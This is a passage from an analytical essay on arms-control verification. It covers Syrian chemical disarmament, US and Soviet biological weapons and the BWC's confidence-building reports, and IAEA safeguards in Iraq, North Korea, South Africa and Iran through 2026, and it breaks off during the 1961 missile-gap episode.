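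Whether a government wants to keep its chemical weapons seems to matter more than how good the inspections are. The same inspectorate dealt with Albania, which had forgotten it had any, and with Assad, who thought sarin and chlorine were helping him win a war. Pressure can make an unwilling government give up weapons, as it did in Syria in 2013, but only while the pressure lasts. Assad gave up most of his chemicals when American bombing was a real prospect and Russia was pressing him to agree. After the ships carrying them had left, the threat faded and Russia went back to protecting him. The inspectors could then ask more questions but could not make him answer.

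## Biological weapons: a ban with voluntary reports

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, although no treaty required it to and no rival had promised anything in return. It had been developing them since the Second World War, with laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, that produced the agents in bulk. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

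### The American renunciation

The American decision followed twenty months of bad publicity. In March 1968 nerve agent from a test at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army range in Utah, drifted onto grazing land, and thousands of sheep died. The Army paid the rancher without accepting blame. In February 1969 NBC broadcast a documentary about the country's chemical and biological weapons, and Richard McCarthy, a New York congressman who saw it, began asking the Army awkward questions. In July the Wall Street Journal reported a nerve agent leak at an American base on Okinawa.

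By then Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review of the whole policy, partly because he expected trouble from Congress. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stock and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make.

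Publicity explains why the government reviewed its policy, but not why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones for retaliation. The scandals were mostly about nerve agents, and the public knew less about biological weapons. For example, the Army had secretly sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco in 1950, but that came out only in the 1970s. Congress responded to the nerve agent accidents by restricting transport and open-air tests.

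Military value better explains the difference between the two decisions. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, sunlight or a change of wind can ruin an attack, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might use germs against it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that American work would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some of the capability but lost the argument.

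Nixon's announcement apparently did not reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet programme, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, US counterintelligence had added to the suspicion by using double agents to feed Moscow false hints that an American programme was continuing in secret.

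### The programme that grew under the ban

In the late 1960s, Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, believing it was worth having even though nobody could verify it. Under the resulting Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a member that suspects another of a violation can either consult that member or ask the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, to investigate.

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the treaty, its leaders decided to modernise the programme with new techniques from molecular biology, and they hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made real medicines. At its height in the 1980s, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, about 60,000 by some estimates. They worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. A plant at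 Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made some 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in about seven months in a war.

The best chance to expose the Soviet biological weapons program came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva for their first review. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Some Western scientists, including Meselson, found that explanation plausible, and no member took the matter to the Security Council.

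Meselson settled the question himself after the Soviet Union fell. In 1992 he led a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Tissue samples that local pathologists had kept through the cover-up showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

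Governments learned about the rest of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States said nothing in public but confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government privately in 1990, when they needed his cooperation on German reunification and other arms treaties. Like the enforcer in Carnegie and Carson's model, they kept quiet about a violation they weren't sure they could reverse, though they probably cared more about protecting Gorbachev than about stopping imitators.

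The private pressure led to some access. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, a laboratory worker told the British inspector David Kelly that staff had been working with smallpox virus, which the institute had no permission to hold. Senior managers then denied it. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but without a Soviet admission. In December Alibek joined a Soviet team on a return visit to the old American sites. By his own account, he saw that the Americans had ended their offensive programme, as Nixon had announced twenty-two years earlier, but his superiors still wanted a report to the contrary. Alibek defected to the United States the following year.

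Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and banned further work. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military sites, with military ones to follow. The first visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams went to drug companies in return, and argued that a wartime weapons plant in Indiana, later owned by Pfizer, was suspicious. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites, and the talks had petered out by the late 1990s. Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The US State Department says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

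The Soviet programme shrank greatly after 1990. The collapse of the Soviet state and its budget accounts for much of the decline, but the defectors and the visits also made the denials hard to keep up, and Yeltsin had little reason to defend his predecessors' secret.

### The forms

In 1986, with the Sverdlovsk dispute unresolved, the treaty's members agreed to exchange annual reports, which diplomats call confidence-building measures. They expanded the forms in 1991 and last revised them in 2011, when they dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists.

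| Form | What it asks a government to report |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, especially those built to contain the most dangerous pathogens |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of infectious disease or toxin poisoning |
| C | Publication of research results |
| E | Laws and regulations that put the treaty into effect |
| F | Past offensive and defensive weapons programmes |
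| G | Factories that make vaccines |

Reports on the previous year are due each 15 April. A cover sheet lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The treaty does not mention the reports. Members called them "politically binding" when they set them up, and have disagreed ever since about whether that means compulsory or encouraged.

Fewer than half of the members reported in any year before 2021. Reporting has since risen, with a record 113 of nearly 190 members filing in 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists another 108 reports by 12 September 2025, and the unit expected a new record. Most of the reports are closed to the public. In one count, only 31 of the 104 reports from 2023 were public, and in August 2025 members had restricted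 65 per cent of that year's reports to other members.

The support unit has a handful of staff, who collect, distribute and count the reports. They have no mandate to analyse the contents, so any checking is left to individual governments. They also don't routinely translate the reports, because an earlier estimate put the cost of human translation at about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. The unit's website now offers optional translation.

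Few members do much reading of each other's reports. In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 of the officials governments had named as contacts for the treaty. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 34 per cent sometimes did, 30 per cent hardly ever did and 29 per cent never did. The unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, gave the figures in a briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), and warned that the group polled might not be representative. The officials who prepare a country's report may also not be the ones who would study a rival's, and an intelligence agency that reads the reports closely has no reason to say so in a poll. Still, 77 per cent of those who answered thought it would be worth discussing the reports together, which the members do not do.

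### What 53 insiders thought of them

The most detailed study of the reports is *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024), by Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They interviewed 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024, including 38 who worked on or with national delegations and 15 independent experts. They promised not to attribute remarks, grouped the responses into 73 themes, and focused mainly on those raised in at least ten of the 37 interviews.

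The delegates found the reports useful mainly at home. Many said that collecting the information taught them what their own country's laboratories were doing, whom to call in other ministries, and where their laws had gaps. People from poorer countries valued the reports as a way to find partners and aid. The interviewees generally thought that the exchange also helped reduce suspicion, its official purpose, but that it faced serious obstacles in doing so.

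Interviewees thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out. Some mistakes in the reports are innocent, because countries disagree about what counts as biological defence. Nobody is responsible for asking governments to explain gaps, and only a few delegations said they had raised questions with another country directly.

The forms are also out of date. They focus on laboratories with the highest level of containment, although scientists can do dangerous work in many others. They also focus on floor space and staff numbers, although modern methods need less of both. Websites carry news of outbreaks long before the forms are due in April. But interviewees warned that fewer countries might fill in longer forms.

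Reports can also be used against the countries that submit them. Russia has proposed that governments also report military biological work they do in other countries. Several interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated and feared it would make legitimate scientific cooperation and aid look sinister. One said the information would be interesting in principle, but the risk of someone twisting it into disinformation was too high. Laboratories abroad were already a subject of dispute. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate, the first time any member of the treaty had used its right to do so. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

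Shearer and colleagues conclude that the reports "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance. This is harsher than most of what their interviewees said. The conclusion appears in the paper's introduction and is based on earlier studies and the low numbers of reports. The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure whether any government had become less suspicious of another. The sample may also be biased in the reports' favor. The team invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and eleven governments declined outright. Those who agreed to be interviewed about the forms probably care about them more than most.

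### The protocol that failed in 2001

News of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many members that the treaty needed inspectors. A group of government experts reported in 1993 that no single technique could verify the ban, but that several together might help. Formal negotiations began in 1995, and in spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Members would have had to declare their defence programmes and their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated accusations.

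The United States rejected the text in July 2001 and said no redrafting would save it. Its negotiators argued that the visits would not catch cheating, because a laboratory can make germs for a weapon with the equipment it uses for vaccines and clean up within hours. They also argued that inspectors would learn secrets about American defences against germ attack and about the products of American drug companies, which had lobbied against intrusive visits. Finally, the United States objected because it wanted to keep export controls on biological equipment, which Iran and several other developing countries considered discriminatory and wanted the protocol to loosen.

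European governments were also unhappy with parts of the text but thought it better than nothing. Other delegations had held out for changes and might not all have accepted it even if the Americans had. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, one refusal was enough to block the text. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference was suspended for a year.

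In September 2001, between the two American refusals, The New York Times revealed that US agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant that could have produced anthrax, to find out how easily others might do the same. The government called the work defensive, and it probably was. But critics pointed out that the United States had left the projects out of its annual reports, and random visits might have uncovered projects like these. This is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model, in a field where military and peaceful work look alike and the equipment is widespread.

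Inspectors can, however, catch a biological programme, as they did in Iraq. UN inspectors obtained suppliers' records showing that the country had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. After Hussein Kamil defected in August, it also admitted putting them into weapons. But the inspectors needed four years, and they had powers that Iraq had to accept because it had been defeated. No text under negotiation in 2001 would have given anyone those powers.

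### Another attempt

For two decades after 2001, the members discussed the treaty every year but did not negotiate verification measures. In 2022 they set up a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including "possible legally binding measures" and work on compliance and verification. The group also decides by consensus.

Progress was slow at first. The group's seventh session, in December 2025, ended with about half of the draft report agreed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of researcher Richard Guthrie's daily accounts. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows that at the treaty's annual meeting the next week, members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the meeting closed on the first of its three days. Of the dozen or so delegations that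 spoke, none explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute, according to CBW Events.

By the end of the ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. They had finished the section on the annual reports and nearly finished the one on verification. According to Guthrie's account of that week, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned any reference to "legally-binding" verification, and it alone resisted letting donors such as the European Union, which is not a member, pay into a fund for scientific cooperation. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of NTI, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, adds that members were still divided over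 controls on transfers, as they had been in 2001.

The group is further from inspections than the percentage suggests. Everything agreed so far is provisional until members accept the whole report. Even then, the verification section would set up another open-ended group to discuss what verification might cover, and the next review conference, due in 2027, would have to approve it. The tenth and last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

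### Did the reports restrain anyone?

The best defence of the annual reports is that nobody designed them to stop cheating. Feakes told delegates in 2025 that the reports are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and that members should not use them to assess compliance. On this view it is unfair to fault them for failing to stop the Soviet programme, which was already well established before the first forms went out.

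The defence is correct about cheats. But the reports were also meant to reduce suspicion, and they have done little of that where it mattered most. The Soviet Union took part from the first year, 1987, while Biopreparat was at its height, and its reports described its institutes as working for peaceful or defensive ends. An honest government and a lying one could file much the same form, so the reports did little to reassure other governments. Russia and the United States still report regularly, and each accuses the other of violating the treaty. Among most other members, there was little suspicion to reduce.

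The reports therefore count as documentation only, rather than restraint or racing, though preparing them has some administrative benefits for the governments that write them. Preparing them could lead to restraint if an official filling in Form A discovered a banned project and had it stopped, but the interviewees described finding contacts and gaps in the law, not weapons.

The treaty's ban has a better claim than its reports to have limited the spread of biological weapons. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping them from spreading as widely as many people had feared. The weapons' defects must also have helped, since they had put the American government off the weapons before the treaty existed.

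Disclosure did not start an arms race in this history. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States announced that it was ending its own, more because the Soviets disbelieved the announcement than because of anything it revealed. Exposure may have caused a milder reaction later. Defectors' accounts of Soviet weapons encouraged the United States to spend more on defence against them, and some of that work, including the copied bomblet, looked to other countries like a weapons programme.

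## Nuclear material: declarations checked by inspectors

The material for a nuclear bomb is harder to make in secret than germs for a weapon. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Producing either requires a large plant that works slowly and leaves traces that laboratories can detect decades later.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on declarations checked by inspectors. It lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals, but they promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire one. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and members that have the technology promise to share it. Members without the bomb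 must also let the IAEA check their nuclear material, a system called safeguards.

### Counting the material

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges, raises that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the used fuel.

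A state under safeguards declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and the IAEA then works much like an auditor. According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, plant operators divide their work into areas, record what enters and leaves each one, and regularly take stock. They then calculate a figure for each area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

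The amount of material measured in a plant rarely matches its records exactly, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors take their own measurements and test whether the gap is larger than these causes could explain. In a big plant this isn't enough. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the error can be as much as 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. As long as the seals and footage are intact, they know that the material they measured last time is still there.

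Inspections aim to detect a theft or diversion before the state can finish a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb parts and sets a goal for how soon it should notice that a bomb's worth is missing.

| Material | Amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks, or 7 to 10 days if already metal | 1 month |
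| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks, or 7 to 10 days if already metal | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these times are based on the cautious assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. Even so, the one-month goal is longer than a well-prepared state would need, so such a state could finish a bomb between two checks. Other governments would also need time to agree on a response.

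### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991 Iraq passed its inspections. The IAEA checked its declared reactor fuel in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and found all of it in place. But inspectors visited only the buildings Iraq had declared. In other buildings on the same site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and at plants elsewhere, thousands of people were trying to enrich uranium and design a nuclear weapon. Iraq was also preparing to extract uranium from the declared fuel between inspections and build one weapon quickly, but the bombing that began in January 1991 stopped this effort.

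The accounts were correct, but they covered only part of the programme. The IAEA already had the formal power to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used that power and had no information about where to look. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in safeguards to the years after 1991, when inspectors began to ask whether a declaration was complete as well as correct.

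The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, its factories for centrifuge parts, and what it does in every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, but they still can't go anywhere they like without a reason.

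The protocol also changes what the IAEA can conclude. In 2024 the IAEA was confident that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. For 61 others, it could say this only of the material they had declared.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. That May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in 1990 from a few damaged fuel rods.

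Inspectors wiped equipment in the plant and sent the samples to laboratories. One form of plutonium decays into americium. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since gives the date of separation. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste it had supposedly left behind. North Korea had evidently separated more than it admitted, but inspectors couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

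American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites near the plant that might hold the missing waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before this was due to take effect. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had already made.

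The United States considered bombing the site and began seeking UN sanctions. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant while inspectors monitored them, and it stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised fuel oil and two modern power reactors that would be less useful for making bombs.

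The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The inspectors' discovery contributed to this restraint. But the deal postponed any inspection of the two waste sites until the new power reactors were well under way, and the inspections never took place. North Korea also secretly began working on uranium enrichment, which the inspectors monitoring the freeze had no means of detecting.

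The United States confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002 and then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003, separated the plutonium in the 8,000 rods, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory who later visited the North Korean plants, has argued that Washington gave up a working freeze on plutonium over an enrichment programme that was still years from making a bomb. Defenders of the decision reply that North Korea was already cheating. Inspectors returned from 2007 to 2009. IAEA plans such as *Safeguards in 2025* have since listed readiness to return as a task.

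### Why people believed South Africa

South Africa had secretly built six uranium bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme in 1989. Workers dismantled the bombs and melted down the uranium, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Its declaration that autumn included the uranium but omitted its use in weapons. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, after other governments and the African National Congress had begun to suspect that South Africa was hiding something.

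In South Africa, as in North Korea, the IAEA had to check the country's account of what it had produced years earlier, and at first the figures for the enrichment plant didn't balance. But the government opened the plant's daily operating records, and inspectors went through them with the staff until the remaining gap was within measurement error. They also interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, visited military sites, examined records of the dismantling, and watched workers fill the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with concrete. South Africa had destroyed its design documents, so the inspectors could not check everything, but by September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no reason to doubt that the declaration was complete.

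A government still hiding bombs could hardly have offered all this. South Africa also had believable reasons to disarm. Cuban troops had left nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted foreign trade and diplomatic acceptance. It was also negotiating the end of white rule, and many historians think it did not want the next government to inherit nuclear weapons.

De Klerk had decided to disarm South Africa more than three years before he announced the decision, so disclosure did not cause the disarmament. But disclosure let other countries stop worrying about a hidden arsenal, which a secret dismantling could not have done.

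### Iran before and under the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak, which could have supplied a reactor suited to making plutonium. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could argue that building Natanz in secret was legal. But inspectors soon found that Iran had also imported uranium and used it to test centrifuges, and had reported neither.

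Iran agreed to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them. It also signed the Additional Protocol and applied it from December 2003 to February 2006 without ratifying it. In 2006 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, reported Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. Iran continued, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. It had also built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which it declared in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly.

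The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers combined limits with closer monitoring. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to run about 5,000 of its older centrifuges at Natanz. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which left much more time to respond to a warning.

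Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors tracked uranium from the mines onwards and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed its own secret supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts. If Iran disputed a request to visit a site, the deal required the dispute to be settled within 24 days. Until the United States left the deal in May 2018, the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was complying with the enrichment limits.

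President Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. In early 2018 Israel took an archive from Tehran that documented Iranian weapons work before 2004. The IAEA later found uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran did not explain them satisfactorily. The monitoring had been good at checking the limits, but it had not established what Iran had done before the deal.

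### A warning that lasted six years

Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and announced each step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on declaring new plants early, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. Two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and going from 60 to 90 per cent takes relatively little further work.

Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, so the IAEA could tell governments every three months how much uranium Iran had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent as the final estimate before the war of June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Rafael Grossi,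 the IAEA's director general, told the Associated Press that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though he stressed that Iran did not have one (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

The warning was accurate but becoming less timely. In 2024 American officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or two. The IAEA had also lost access to the workshops, so it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had and could not rule out a secret plant.

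On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

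### Shut out of the bombed sites

In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, after the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Iran let inspectors into sites that had not been bombed, but it did not let them into the damaged plants or tell them what had been inside.

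The Arms Control Association judged that autumn that the stockpile had probably survived the bombing. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Grossi joined American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva twice that month to advise on verification.

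On 28 February, two days after the second of those meetings, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a new war. The IAEA stopped its inspections once more. Satellite pictures later showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement to end the fighting. Grossi said the agreement required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted on keeping the key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Fighting had escalated again by September, and the talks stalled.

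According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter, and the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Inspectors had last seen the 60 per cent stockpile on 10 June 2025, seventeen months earlier, although the IAEA aims to check such material every month. The IAEA also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Grossi urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return.

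### Did declaring make Iran less safe?

Iran argues that two nuclear powers bombed its plants after it had let inspectors into them. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, called the attacks unprecedented and said that the threat of more made normal inspections "legally impossible and materially impracticable". In August 2026 Iran's nuclear chief demanded a special protocol for inspecting damaged sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). That November Iran told the IAEA's members that nothing guaranteed that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks". The United States, which sits on the Board, was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

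The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which have led the pressure on Iran, call this "stonewalling". The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* reports that they cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

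Iran's fear is reasonable, and it resembles the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspections make an attack more rewarding. Iran has more reason for it now than before the strikes. Exiles and Western governments had exposed Natanz and Fordow, so Iran's declarations did not give away their locations. But an attacker now wants to know where the surviving uranium is, and inspectors would have to find that out.

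The bombing only partly explains Iran's restrictions on inspectors. The Board found Iran non-compliant the day before the bombing began, over questions that had been open for six years, and Iran had dropped the Additional Protocol four years before that. Iran's foreign ministry still said in September 2026 that its supposed non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks turned partial restrictions into a nearly complete closure and gave Iran a better reason for it.

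The IAEA also cannot offer the guarantee that Iran wants. It can keep its data confidential, but only the United States and Israel can promise not to attack.

### Who could act on the warning

The Security Council responded to the IAEA's report on Iran in 2006 because Russia and China were willing to vote for sanctions. The sanctions, along with later American and European limits on Iranian oil sales, helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal. Iran's nuclear programme continued in the meantime, and the thousands of centrifuges it had installed gave Iran more to bargain with.

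After the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, the Council did nothing of substance for more than three years. By the time it imposed sanctions, North Korea had tested a bomb. In 1994 the United States could act on the inspectors' findings by itself because it could both threaten North Korea and offer it fuel and reactors. After 2002 it stopped offering benefits, and threats alone did not work.

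The Board hesitated even to report its finding on Iran to the Security Council. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint Western statement published by the UK government, says the Board held off at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026, each time to give Iran another chance. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia, China and Niger against. Russia and China can veto any new measure, so the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely.

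Israel and the United States had meanwhile acted without the Council. Their strikes in 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, which no resolution had achieved. The strikes also ended the monitoring that had shown how much uranium Iran had, so anyone deciding today whether to bomb Iran again or make a deal with it knows less about its uranium than they did on 12 June 2025.

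Iran's neighbours have had the same warnings. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would get a nuclear weapon as soon as possible if Iran did. So far no government in the region has openly started a weapons programme in response to the IAEA's figures, perhaps partly because they describe uranium and not a finished bomb.

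## Nuclear arsenals: what rivals learned about each other

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require anyone to count the warheads of the five countries it allows to keep them. The United States and the Soviet Union had to find out about each other's arsenals themselves, and in the late 1950s American estimates of the Soviet arsenal were badly wrong.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, spent several years boasting about missiles he did not have. In 1959 he claimed that one factory had produced 250 in a year. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say this when the country had only two or three, and Khrushchev replying that the important thing was for the Americans to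 believe it.

In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. They based this on what Soviet factories could produce if the government put missiles first, because they had little evidence of actual production. U-2 spy planes had photographed only strips of the country. President Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, but he could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that there was a "missile gap" and won.

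In August 1960, an American spy satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961, the official American estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers, though the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. After more pictures, the agencies cut the estimate in September to between 10 and 25, which was still above the real number of about four.

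The Kennedy administration decided to let Moscow know that it had learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and American officials thought his false claims about Soviet missiles were making him bolder. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He did not mention satellites or give a number for Soviet missiles. Officials also briefed allied governments, including some they knew Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same thing from its own agents.

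### Did the speech lead to the Cuban crisis?

Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau and later described those briefings, thought the disclosure helped push Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but it had hundreds of shorter-range ones that could reach American cities from Cuba. Khrushchev planned to send about 60 missiles, and he wrote in his memoirs that they would have evened up the balance of power.

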